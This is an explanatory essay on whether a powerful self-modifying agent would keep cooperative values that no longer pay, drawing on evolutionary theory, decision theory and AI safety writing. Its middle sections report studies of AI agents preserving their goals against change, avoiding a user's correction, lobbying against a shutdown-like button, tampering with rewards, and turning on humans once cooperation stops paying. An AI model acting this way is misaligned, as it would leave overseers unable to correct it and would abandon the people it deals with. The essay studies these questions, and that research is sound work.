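# Would a reflective, self-modifying agent keep cooperative values that no longer pay?

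## What is being asked

A cooperative value is a disposition to give weight to others' interests, keep agreements or deal fairly. Biologists usually explain such values by saying that individuals who cooperated did better and left more offspring than those who did not. An agent (a person, animal or computer program that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others) can care about its partners for their own sake because caring was once useful. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about what happens to that caring when it stops being useful, if the agent understands where its values came from and can change them.

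The disagreement concerns a story in three stages. At first, an agent lives among others of roughly equal strength. It can't just take what it needs, because the others can fight back or stop dealing with it, so it does better by sharing, trading and keeping its word. Then selection over many generations, or training over many rounds, produces agents that care about their partners whether or not a given deal benefits them. Finally, one of these agents becomes strong enough to take what it used to trade for, and nobody can punish it. It can also read and rewrite the part of itself that produces its values, and it knows that it is fond of its partners because fondness used to bring it food, or reward in training.

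Rich and powerful people may need few partners, but they cannot edit their own brains to remove their conscience. A program might be able to do something close to that, so some of the writing on this question comes from people who worry about AI. One example is *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to a book about powerful AI. It builds its definitions from ordinary human cases.

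### The terms

A terminal value, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it wants only because it helps to get something else. In the supplement's example, a person wants orange juice because they like the taste, but opens a car door only to get to the supermarket. If the shop is closed, they no longer have a reason to open the door, though they still want the juice. One thing can have both kinds of value, as juice does for someone who also wants the vitamin C.

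Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, draws the same line with numbers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes the action:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose juice is worth 10 to a shopper, going without is worth 0, and the shop has juice nine times in ten. The trip then has an expected value of 9. If the shopper learns that the shelf is empty, the value of the trip falls to 0, but juice is still worth 10. In the standard theory, learning facts can change how much an agent values the means to its ends, but it never changes the agent's utility function.

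People don't separate means from ends so neatly. Someone who has driven the same road to the grocery store a hundred times may grow attached to it and feel a little sad when they move to another city. They first valued the drive only as a means of getting groceries, but now they also value it somewhat for its own sake. A value that develops this way is an internalized value.

The word "instrumental" is harder to apply to values produced by evolution. The driver wanted groceries first and then came to like the road, but our ancestors did not start out wanting reproductive success and then come to like their friends. Affection for friends helped them pass on their genes, though nobody planned that. So when an agent finds out that its kindness "was only instrumental", it may be learning that the kindness served an end the agent never had.

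Fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. A childless aunt who feeds her sister's children through a bad winter adds to her own fitness, since the children carry some of her genes. A selection product is a trait that exists because its earlier bearers left more copies than others did, whether through reproduction, imitation or training. A sweet tooth is an example, if the usual explanation is right that ancestors who sought out ripe fruit ate better than those who did not.

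Reflection means examining one's own values and resolving any conflicts among them. A man who enjoys gossip but also wants to be loyal to his friends may notice that the two conflict, and give up the gossip. If he continues until further thought no longer changes his values, he has reached reflective equilibrium. Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own program, instructions or values, or designing a successor. Humans do this slowly and with poor tools. A smoker who asks a doctor for a drug to reduce his cravings is changing what he will want, and a founder who writes a charter for the people who will run the firm after her is shaping her successors.

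"Pay" also needs a definition, because acting on a terminal value always pays by that value's own measure. A woman who cares about her neighbour's welfare gets something she wants whenever she helps him. In the sense that makes the question hard, a cooperative value no longer pays when an agent loses resources, safety or offspring by acting on it and gains none of these in return.

### Why selection might produce real caring

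In 1971, the biologist Robert Trivers gave the classic account of cooperation between unrelated individuals, which he called reciprocal altruism. Helping can spread by natural selection if the help tends to be returned later and those who take without returning it lose out. For example, if a favour sets the helper back by 1 unit and benefits the receiver by 4, the helper gains on average when the chance of getting an equal favour back is better than one in four. An essay in *Prospect* describes vampire bats' reasons for feeding their neighbours as "ultimately selfish".

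That claim depends heavily on the word "ultimately." *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) summarizes two kinds of explanation that biologists separate: ultimate explanations concern why a behaviour exists, and proximate explanations concern how it works. Returned favours belong to the ultimate explanation of friendship, while the proximate explanation is that people like their friends. Trivers went on to explain friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust and part of guilt, along with suspicion and some forms of hypocrisy, as the psychological machinery that regulates exchange in humans. A selfish-sounding account of why sympathy evolved doesn't make the sympathy less real.

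If selection favours helping only when an animal gains more from exchanging favours than it loses, it could have produced animals that calculate this and help when they expect to gain. Why, then, did fondness evolve?

Part of the answer is that calculation takes effort. To work out each case, an animal would have to remember what every partner did, estimate how likely the two are to meet again, and guess who is watching. A standing fondness for those who have treated it well gives nearly the same answers with far less effort. The AI supplement explains curiosity in a similar way, as a blunt impulse that replaces a calculation of what new information is worth. This reason for caring weakens as an agent gets better at calculating, because the fondness then saves it less effort.

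The rest of the answer is about trust, and it applies even to an agent that can calculate without effort. In an invented example, Ann owns a boat and can lend it to Ben for a day's fishing. If she keeps it at home, each of them ends the day with 1. If she lends it and Ben shares the catch, each gets 3. If he keeps the whole catch, he gets 5 and she gets nothing. If Ben only calculates his payoff, he will keep the catch once he has the boat, since 5 is more than 3. Ann can foresee this, so she keeps the boat at home and Ben gets 1. But if Ben would feel bad about cheating her, and she can tell, she lends him the boat, he shares the catch, and he gets 3. He gives up 2 by sharing, but ends the day 2 better off than if Ann had kept the boat.

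The economist Robert Frank built a model of tastes around problems of this kind in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). In his example, a blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush is a great advantage when a deal needs trust. Frank developed the idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988), where emotions such as guilt and anger hold people to a course they would otherwise abandon out of immediate self-interest. A coldly calculating person can make the same promises as someone with a conscience but, if Frank is right, cannot easily produce the involuntary signs of having one.

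Whether Ben does better by being fair then depends on how well Ann can judge his character from his face. Say that she judges it correctly with probability *p*, and lends the boat to anyone who looks fair to her. A fair Ben can expect 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. An unfair Ben gets the boat only when she misjudges him, and can expect 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Fairness does better only when *p* is above two thirds. Other payoffs would move this threshold, but there is one whenever cheating a trusting partner is the most profitable option.

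The need to judge other people's character also limits how far honesty can spread. Collins explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that if everyone is honest, nobody has a reason to check, so cheats thrive. But if nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people gain a lot by seeking each other out. We should therefore expect a mixture of sincere cooperators and people who pretend to be sincere.

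A feeling can also sustain cooperation when calculation no longer supports it. Del Corral (2015), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, points out that a promise is useful only when there is some temptation to break it and the other side believes it. Once the other side has acted on the promise, keeping it no longer serves the person who made it. Concern for reputation is enough to make people keep their promises in many such cases, but when nobody is watching or the two will never deal with each other again, guilt can still motivate them.

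Threats have the same structure as promises, and Frank's book opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys. A family known to take revenge at any cost is safer from attack, even though the revenge itself gains it nothing. If fairness arose this way, a taste for vengeance may have too, and an agent looking back over its own history would find both.

The logic of the boat example is sound within its limits, but it is less certain that human emotions evolved to solve that problem. Collins admires Frank's book but complains that it neglects ordinary prudence, citing experiments in which people adjust their honesty to the chance of being caught and the size of the prize. They would not do so if conscience simply overrode calculation. *Emotions as strategic signals* makes a more basic objection, rejecting the game theory behind Frank's account. It classes that account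 as a version of "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's 1986 proposal that a rational agent should keep to cooperative agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when breaking them would pay. The article holds that critics have already done devastating damage to that proposal.

Alger and Weibull reach a similar conclusion through a different line of theory. They used mathematical models to study which preferences natural selection favours, and found a blend of self-interest and morality. The moral part judges an action by what would happen if others did it too, as when someone holding a sweet wrapper imagines a street where everybody drops theirs. They call the environments in their models "starkly simplified", so the result shows that selection can favour terminal moral concern, but not how often it has done so.

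An agent can earn trust without caring about anyone, either through a long record of honest dealing or by letting others inspect how it reaches decisions. The second stage of the story could still happen, and the models describe conditions under which it would. But an artificial agent's training and inner workings differ from ours, so the same pressures may or may not leave it with the same kind of caring.

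### Three different questions

This section assumes that the agent does care and is now strong. The question "Does it keep its cooperative values?" can mean at least three things, and people often argue about one while offering evidence about another.

One question is whether the agent still acts on the value when doing so leaves it worse off. For example, a waiter who is short of rent money might find that a customer has overpaid by fifty dollars. The question is then whether he runs after her to return it.

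Another question is whether the agent endorses the value, meaning that it would choose to keep it. If the waiter were offered a pill that permanently removed his scruple, he might return the customer's money, resent his conscience for it, and then take the pill. Or he might keep the money, feel ashamed, and refuse the pill because he wants to be a person who would have returned it. In both cases, his conduct is poor evidence of what he endorses. Likewise, an experiment that records how much money people share with a stranger measures their conduct but gives little evidence of how those people would change their own motives if they could.

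The last question is whether agents that keep the value survive. An honest shopkeeper can deal fairly to the end, be proud of it, and still go bankrupt because the shop across the road waters its milk. If this happens on every street, honest shops disappear even though no shopkeeper changed his mind. An agent without rivals, however, can keep a value that drains its resources for as long as it likes. An agent strong enough to no longer need partners may therefore also have no competitors who could drive it out for caring about them.

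A self-modifying agent could also choose to keep a value and still lose it by making a mistake when it rewrites itself.

### Four views

There are four main answers to the question of endorsement. Some hold that an agent protects whatever it wants for its own sake, including cooperation, because it judges every proposed change by the values it has at the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. Others expect reflection to remove cooperative values, since an agent that reorganizes its own mind will find that they are an old tool it can replace with calculation. A third view, rooted in bargaining theory, is that an agent gains by binding itself to cooperate while it still needs partners, and then keeps to its terms after it no longer needs them. Finally, some philosophers deny that rationality settles the matter. They think two agents could both reason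 without error, yet one could keep its fondness for its partners while the other deleted it.

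## The view that an agent protects the values it holds for their own sake

An agent that cares about its partners has a reason to keep caring. If it stopped, it would do less for them, and it does not want them to get less. On this view, fondness that began as a way of getting food or reward gives the agent the same reason to keep caring as fondness from any other source.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, he explains that a system's changes to its own program affect it for the rest of its existence. Improvements therefore have lasting benefits, but a mistake that alters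 its goals would leave it working for the wrong thing. He imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them, after which it uses all its abilities to destroy them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the point more carefully under the name goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Spelled out, the argument runs:

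1. An agent chooses by predicting what each available action would lead to, and it scores those futures with the values it has when it chooses.
2. For an agent that can edit itself, removing one of its values is an available action.
3. An agent without the value would do less of what the value favours.
4. So the future in which the agent removes the value scores lower, other things being equal, than the future in which it leaves the value alone.

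In Step 1, the values an agent has before the change take priority over those it would have afterwards. Some philosophers doubt that this priority has a rational basis, but the step is hard to dispute as a description of how a planning agent works, because the agent can only choose using the values it has at the time.

Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* works through a well-known example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gandhi doesn't want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. He refuses because he expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he regards those deaths as bad.

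Gandhi doesn't ask where his pacifism came from or whether he would enjoy life as a murderer. Perhaps he would enjoy it, but that wouldn't move him, because he wants people to stay alive and his contentment wouldn't bring his victims back.

Arbital applies the same reasoning to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would refuse to remove that goal because fewer paperclips would result. So the argument applies to cooperative values only because it applies to all final goals, including cruelty and revenge.

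This view covers only values an agent holds for their own sake, not instrumental ones. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. He describes an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi and treats humans well as long as this gets it more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying them, it turns on them at once. That agent can stop cooperating without editing itself. Whether an agent keeps cooperating after it stops benefiting therefore depends on whether it internalized its concern for its partners or only ever found them useful.

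Bostrom also thinks that, for software, keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program can run as several copies or move to another machine, and a copy with the same goals will carry on the same work. If such a program cared about a partner, it could accept being switched off and replaced by a successor that cared just as much, but it would have a reason to resist one that cared less, even if that successor kept all its memories.

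### A worked example

Suppose a strong agent holds 100 units of some resource and can leave 10 of them to a partner who can do nothing for it in return. The agent scores each outcome like this:

score = its own units + *w* × the partner's units

The weight *w* measures how much the agent cares about its partner. Suppose *w* is 2, so a unit the partner has counts twice as much as one the agent has. If the agent shares, it keeps 90 and the partner has 10, for a score of 90 + 2 × 10 = 110. If it takes everything, the score is 100, so it shares.

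The agent can now delete its concern for the partner, which would set *w* to 0 and lead its successor to take everything. It refuses because its *w* is still 2 when it decides, so it values that outcome at 100, compared with 110 if it keeps its concern.

With *w* at 0.5, sharing now scores 90 + 5 = 95 and taking everything scores 100, so the agent takes everything and the partner gets nothing. The agent could still lose by deleting its concern for the partner. Suppose it later gets a chance to give the partner 10 units by giving up only 3 of its own. If it has kept its concern, it will take that chance and end with 97 + 5 = 102, rather than the 100 it would end with after deleting it.

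More generally, the agent makes a gift whenever *w* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *c* is what the agent gives up and *b* is what the partner gains. For each opportunity to give, keeping the concern is worth *w* × *b* − *c* if that is positive and nothing otherwise, so the total can't be negative. As long as a value takes up no room and nobody rewards the agent for removing it, the agent can at best break even by deleting it. With *w* at 0.2, the agent would break even by deleting the concern here, because it would make neither gift.

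The partner gains little from this. The agent with a *w* of 0.5 has kept its cooperative value and would refuse to give it up, yet it still took everything on the first occasion. An agent can protect a value and still let other values outweigh it nearly every time. This agent would also refuse an offer to raise its *w* from 0.5 to 2, because it would foresee its more generous successor giving away 10 units in the first round. By its present standard, that scores 95, against 100 for taking everything.

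An agent may also give up a value if it is offered enough to do so. If the agent with a *w* of 2 is offered an extra 15 units to delete its concern, its successor would keep all 115. Since 115 is more than 110, the agent accepts. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, writing as erratio, raised harder cases of this kind for the Gandhi example. A serial killer might be hiding under Gandhi's bed, or Gandhi might be the only person able to kill a researcher who is about to complete a hostile AI. If Gandhi wants as few murders as possible and expects the pill to prevent more than it causes, swallowing it serves his present values. If his pacifism is a rule against killing anyone himself, he may still refuse. On this argument, an agent will serve its present values, which usually, though not always, means keeping them.

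### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put Omohundro's informal argument into mathematical form and looked for the places where it fails. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be any function it likes. The researchers deliberately exaggerated this freedom so that a result showing the agent to be safe would also hold for less capable agents.

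Each step brings the agent a utility between 0 and 1. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total value of a future is

u(step 1) + γ × u(step 2) + γ² × u(step 3) + …

The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, that is 10.

The formula does not specify which utility function the agent uses to score the later steps, or whose decisions it expects to shape them. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ on these two points.

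| Agent | Scores later steps with | Expects later actions to follow | If offered a function that rates everything at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have by then | its present policy | accepts |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | doesn't mind either way |
| Realistic | its present function | the policy it will have by then | refuses |

A policy here is a rule that tells the agent what to do after any given history.

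The researchers give the example of a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug, typing a certain command changes the program's utility function so that it returns 1 whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent types the command because it wants high scores in the future and doesn't care which function produces them. Afterwards it has no interest in chess, and in the worst case it wants only to survive so that the scores continue. The realistic agent sees that its future self would have no reason to play well, evaluates that outcome with its current utility function, and doesn't type the command. The ignorant agent doesn't see that modifying itself would change its later behavior, so it may or may not type the command, and could just as easily damage its own circuits.

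The agent with 100 units and a *w* of 2 illustrates the difference for a cooperative value. Suppose someone offers it 1 extra unit to delete its concern for its partner. If it is realistic, it expects its successor to keep all 101 units, which it values less than the 110 it gets by declining, so it declines. If it is ignorant, it expects to go on sharing as before, with 91 units for itself and 10 for the partner. It values that at 111 and accepts, but its successor then keeps everything. The agent has given up sharing, which was worth 10 to it, for 1 extra unit because it misjudged what it would do after the change.

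A hedonistic version of the agent would reject this offer, since a successor that counts only its own units could score 101 at most. But it would accept a function that rated every outcome at a million. It would then lose its concern for its own 100 units as well as for its partner, so the loss would not be specific to cooperation.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its own standard, every policy it later switches to will also choose the best actions by its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that are harmless by that original function. Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies. Ten years later, *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites the result in similar terms, as showing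 that self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent evaluates the future with its current utility function.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because such an agent maximizes the same quantity that they use to measure performance. The theorem is a good check on Omohundro's reasoning and shows exactly which kind of agent he must have had in mind, but it isn't evidence that any existing or future system will be of that kind.

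The proof also depends on demanding conditions. The agent must know how every modification would affect its later behaviour, an assumption the researchers say should be relaxed. It must also be a perfect optimizer, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that makes small errors when it rewrites itself. The guarantee applies only to situations the agent actually reaches, and its policy might be terrible in others. The theorem also covers only the utility function, so a chess program that refuses to change its goal might still tamper with the board to appear to be winning.

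The remaining condition matters most for cooperation. The proof assumes that neither the agent's expectations about the world nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. In effect, nobody else notices and reacts to what the agent wants. That is a reasonable simplification for a chess program, but cooperative values may exist because others do notice, as when Ann lends Ben her boat based on what she reads in his face.

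Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna divide this condition into three requirements in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent's reward function must be private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world. It must carry no information about what the world will do next, and it must score only states of the world, never the reward function itself. If the reward function isn't private, they note, an agent may want to change it to convince others that the agent is inclined to cooperate.

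The same paper includes a small simulated world in which a builder might not want an agent to preserve its goal. The agent is supposed to gather diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. An agent that anticipates how the correction would change its later actions goes around the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions has no reason to take the detour, so it walks past the user, is corrected, and gathers diamonds. Much the same failure to anticipate a change in its own behavior led the ignorant agent to give up its concern in exchange for 1 unit. The failure is useful here because it lets someone repair a bad goal, but it would leave a good goal just as exposed to change.

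Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, showed how to add a layer to a utility-maximizing agent so that it will not resist changes by authorized people. In his example, an agent runs a car factory and earns more from petrol cars than from electric ones until the public presses a button that stops petrol car production. Without the layer, the agent diverts part of its output into lobbying for the button to be pressed later. Holtman proved that the layer removes this resistance, at least where nothing in the agent's surroundings is powerful and hostile enough to break the layer. His result supports Omohundro's claim that designers could counteract the drives he described, but the agent still has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer.

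### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals.

The one he develops most is social signalling. If others can see an agent's goals, the agent may miss good deals because they don't trust it. It may therefore make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify this. This gives an agent a reason to acquire a cooperative value, or a further reason to keep one it already has.

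Signalling can also give an agent a reason to become less cooperative. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that changes its utility function so that it wants to retaliate even when doing so harms it, then shows this to its enemies to deter them. An agent that keeps giving in to extortion because it cares about others might change its values in the same way. Neither signalling reason applies to an agent so strong that it doesn't need to reassure or deter anyone. The basic argument for keeping its concern for others still applies to that agent.

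Other people may also have preferences about what an agent wants, and the agent may change its goals to satisfy or frustrate them. This exception has more force for cooperative values than for most others, because partners usually have preferences about whether an agent cares about them, while objects such as paperclips have none. It usually favours keeping the value, because people like to be cared about. But a caring agent might also weaken its own caring for the sake of the person it cares about. If a grown son found his mother's concern suffocating and begged her to worry about him less, her concern for what he wants would give her a reason to turn her worry down, if she could.

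Some agents also have preferences about their own goals. Bostrom mentions someone who wants to become a person moved by compassion. Such a person has two reasons to refuse a pill that would remove her kindness, because taking it would harm others and make her someone she doesn't want to be. An agent could also want to be free of motives it didn't choose. The agent with a *w* of 2 gives up 10 by deleting its concern, so it will delete that concern if freedom from inherited motives is worth more than 10 to it. This is the clearest way that learning about a value's origin could lead an agent to remove the value without making a mistake by its own standards, but the agent must already care about origins.

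Bostrom gives the example of a couple deciding to have a child. They may not like children much, but they expect to love this one for its own sake once it arrives. He suggests that they may want to become people who care in that way, or may want the life of a parent and accept the change in values it brings. People do knowingly accept changes to their final values, and this does not look like a mistake.

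The last exception is that an agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if storing or processing that part uses resources worth more than the part is ever likely to be. The agent with a *w* of 0.5 gains 2 if it gets the chance to help at little sacrifice. If the probability of that is one in a thousand, keeping the concern is worth 0.002, and the agent should delete it if the resources needed to store it are worth more than that. Omohundro thought the case unlikely to matter much. It would matter most for an agent that expects never to meet anyone it could help, and deletion would then harm nobody unless the agent's forecast was wrong. An agent that lives among weaker neighbours, which is the case people worry about, has opportunities to help them every day.

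In a footnote, Bostrom adds the case of an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which rates an action partly by what choosing it would be evidence for. Such an agent might believe that others like it exist elsewhere and treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. It could then adopt an altruistic goal towards them to gain evidence that they have done the same. Bostrom notes that it could get an equivalent result by acting on each occasion as if it had the goal, so this gives it a reason to act kindly but not to change its values.

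### Where the value has to be

All of these calculations assume that *w* is part of the formula the agent uses to choose, including when it chooses whether to edit itself. An agent can behave cooperatively for years even if this assumption is false.

Preston Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, doubts that today's large language models meet this condition. He holds that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind a system with a fixed final goal and an explicit utility function, whereas a language model takes up whatever goals its users bring and contains them "as a river contains water". This is a stronger objection to Omohundro, who expected systems to write out their utility functions explicitly, than to the bare argument, which requires only an agent that counts its partner's welfare when it compares futures. But if Estep is right that a language model's goals are always changing, it may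 have no lasting concern for anyone that could weigh against removing that concern.

The same doubt arises for people. In the boat example, Ben has Ann's boat, and he gets 3 if he shares the catch with her and 5 if he keeps it. Suppose he counts Ann's gains equally with his own. Sharing then scores 3 + 3 = 6 and keeping scores 5, so he shares. If someone offers him a pill that would end his concern for her, he foresees that he would keep the catch after taking it. By his current values, that scores 5 instead of 6, so he refuses the pill.

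Suppose instead that Ben cares nothing for Ann, but that cheating her would give him a pang of guilt as bad as losing 4. Keeping the catch scores 5 − 4 = 1 and sharing scores 3, so he shares again. Ann sees the same honest face and gets the same half of the fish. But this Ben experiences his conscience as a burden, and the pill would let him keep the catch and score the full 5, so he will take the pill once he has the boat.

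## The view that reflection would remove cooperative values

The Ben who takes the pill makes no mistake by his own standards, because his conscience was only a burden to him. The AI researcher Nate Soares expects a powerful AI to treat its kindness much the same way. He thinks training would leave it with a loose set of habits and partial concerns that happened to earn reward, and that it would lose most of these once it began to resolve the conflicts and inefficiencies in its own mind.

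Soares and Yudkowsky argue for this view in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They agree that an agent judges changes to itself by its present values. In the section *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that an AI will fix whatever it considers a flaw, which may differ from what we consider a flaw. A serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined probably becomes more dangerous, not kinder. Even if developers gave an AI some scraps of humane goals, it might decide that on balance it would rather have other goals, and the developers' progress "might be undone in an afternoon".

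An agent could reach that decision by finding a better way to achieve what its kindness achieved, noticing that its kindness is inconsistent, or concluding from abstract reasoning that kindness is a mistake.

### Replacing a feeling with a calculation

Soares and Yudkowsky's most detailed example of the better tool is curiosity, which they discuss in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the supplement. Animals investigate strange things because they feel curious, and some of what they find is useful. But an agent can get the same benefit by estimating what a piece of information is worth.

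Suppose an agent passes a patch of discoloured ground. It thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that something worth 100 lies underneath, and digging would take 1 unit of effort. The expected gain from digging is 100/50 − 1 = 1, so it digs. If the ground is frozen and digging would take 5 units, it walks on. A curious animal might dig in both cases, or lose interest in both.

In reply to the objection that the most valuable discoveries are unpredictable, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an agent can learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. For example, it could always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but check discoloured ground only when digging is easy. It could also adjust this policy much faster than evolution adjusts an instinct. The more useful explanation is not always the more satisfying one. People once found it satisfying to explain lightning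 by an angry Thor, and many students find the far more useful physics dull.

When people are curious, they feel an impulse to investigate, enjoy following it, and think well of themselves for enjoying it. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that separate mental mechanisms produce these attitudes, so an AI could have the impulse without any fondness for it. Such an AI would have no reason to keep the impulse after finding a better method.

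On this view, the argument also applies to honour, filial duty and friendship. An agent that calculates well could replace its fondness for its partners with a record of who returned which favours and how likely each partner is to be useful again. An agent guided by this record would treat its partners much as it did out of fondness while they remained useful, but would drop them once they no longer were.

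Much of the curiosity essay is about whether an agent would add a drive it lacks, rather than remove one it has. Soares and Yudkowsky compare adding a drive to a chess grandmaster trying to become sentimentally attached to pawns, or someone taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. These comparisons give good reasons not to acquire a useless attachment, but someone who already loves a friend is in a different position. They claim only that an AI that already has a basic curiosity drive "might well choose to replace it". They consider calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but not a guaranteed one.

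A calculation is more efficient than a feeling only relative to some goal. Soares and Yudkowsky explain in a note that an AI would want to use its limited resources well so that it could get more of whatever else it wants, and that they don't expect most AIs to love efficiency for its own sake. An agent that wants only its own gain would do better with a ledger than with fondness, but an agent whose goal includes its friend's welfare would be foolish to replace fondness with a ledger of its own gain.

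An agent with the second goal might still remove the feeling. A surgeon operating on her own sister might want to switch off her affection for an hour to keep her hands steady, because steady hands would serve her sister better than the feeling would. Losing a warm feeling therefore doesn't show that an agent has stopped caring, and the agent might even need to lose the feeling to keep the value.

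### Making an inconsistent value consistent

A value can also apply in some situations but not in others that seem relevantly similar. Many people would jump into a pond to save a drowning child but do little for a child dying out of sight. Soares suggests that most people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. He imagines an AI that is kind only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. If the AI notices this, it could extend its kindness to everyone or discard it.

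The agent with 100 units from the earlier examples would want to do something about this, because otherwise it would waste resources working against itself. Suppose its *w*, the weight it gives to its partner's units, is 2 when it can see the partner and 0 when it can't. It is outside the partner's door and knows that if it goes in, it will give away 10 units. With *w* at 0, it scores going in at 90 and staying out at 100, so it would give up almost 10 units for a lock that kept it out. If it were already inside, it would score sharing at 110 and be glad there was no lock.

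The agent can end the conflict by setting *w* to 2 everywhere or to 0 everywhere. Both settings are consistent, so a desire for consistency doesn't favor either. Whether the value survives may therefore depend on where the agent is when it edits itself. If it is looking at its partner, it foresees that it will otherwise neglect that partner later, and it chooses 2. If it is alone, it foresees giving away units it would rather keep, and it chooses 0.

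Humans have resolved some conflicts of this kind by extending their concern. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* mentions people who saw no reason to care about slavery because the enslaved were outside their own group, but later decided that it mattered. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that people often settle inner conflicts in favour of kindness, and that wiser people may do so more often. But they regard this as a fact about some humans, whose minds already contain pulls towards both harmony and spite. An AI might have to reconcile two drives that are unrelated to harmony or spite.

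### Letting abstract reasoning decide

In Soares's last example, an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory in general. It decides that game theory is the right way to settle such matters and replaces its kindness with other tools that serve the same purpose.

In the boat example, Ben shares the catch when he thinks about Ann. But when he studies the same situation on paper, he writes down payoffs of 3 for sharing and 5 for keeping, and concludes that a rational borrower keeps everything. He may then regard sharing with Ann as a weakness to correct.

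But game theory doesn't determine what anyone should want. The numbers are supposed to reflect everything a player cares about. If Ben counts Ann's gains equally with his own, he should have written 6 for sharing and 5 for keeping, and sharing would then be the rational choice under the same theory. He left his concern for Ann out of the calculation, then treated the result as a reason to give up that concern.

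Soares can grant that an agent would be making an error if it deleted its cooperative values. He compares this to the relatively naive mistake of people who read a few philosophy books and commit themselves to nihilism. Making the mistake once could be enough to remove the values permanently, because the agent would no longer want them back. Still, it is awkward to predict that an extremely intelligent agent will make a naive mistake about its own preferences.

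The argument is more convincing if the agent's concern never reached its abstract thinking. Ben might care about Ann when he sees her but be indifferent to her when he plans his life. It's then unclear whether 6 is the correct number, since he would enter 3 when planning. He has the same kind of conflict as the agent outside the door, except that his kindness depends on how he is thinking, not on what he can see.

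### Small differences and large effects

Soares calls his specific examples implausible, but uses them to illustrate his general claim that slight differences in how an agent resolves its inner conflicts can lead to very different final values.

One example is a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. On reflection, the person may give up mockery because of the unease, even though the enjoyment was much stronger. The strength of a motive today is therefore a poor guide to whether it will survive. Soares and Yudkowsky also mention people they know who trace their adult outlook to a single thought they had at the age of five, six or seven. These people doubt that they would have had the same thought later, or that it would have mattered as much if they had.

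Two agents with identical values could end up with different ones if they settle conflicts between their motives differently. Suppose both feel kindness intensely but only face to face, and feel a mild thriftiness all day. An agent that favours whichever motive feels stronger would keep its kindness, while one that favours whichever motive guides more of its decisions would keep its thrift.

If outcomes are this sensitive, kindness should sometimes win, as the unease did. Soares's further reason for expecting it to lose is that human kindness is so detailed. A kind agent has to settle how far to adopt another's aims, how long to be patient, what counts as cheating, and when tolerance should turn into friendship. He thinks an agent built differently from us would settle these questions differently, and that we would not recognize most of the results as kindness. Our empathy may depend on using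 the same mental machinery to model other people and ourselves, so that picturing another person's pain hurts, and an AI might not have that overlap.

The claim that where reflection ends depends heavily on where it starts also needs its own argument, since many starting points might lead to the same values. Soares's examples show that small differences can matter, but they don't show how often they do.

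An agent that already values altruism and approves of valuing it can also protect its altruism. When it looks for ways to resolve its remaining conflicts, it can foresee which would weaken its altruism and avoid them. It would set *w* to 2 everywhere because it would count the alternative as a loss. This defence doesn't protect a value that affects what the agent does but doesn't yet influence how the agent edits itself. If the agent starts making large changes to itself at that stage, it won't try to preserve the value.

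### One value among many

Supporters of shard theory, a proposal about how learned minds work, are more hopeful than Soares about passing on values through training. They picture a mind as a collection of "shards", each a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells a detailed, openly speculative story about such a mind. Trainers reward a robot for approaching diamonds, and it still wants diamonds after it becomes very intelligent.

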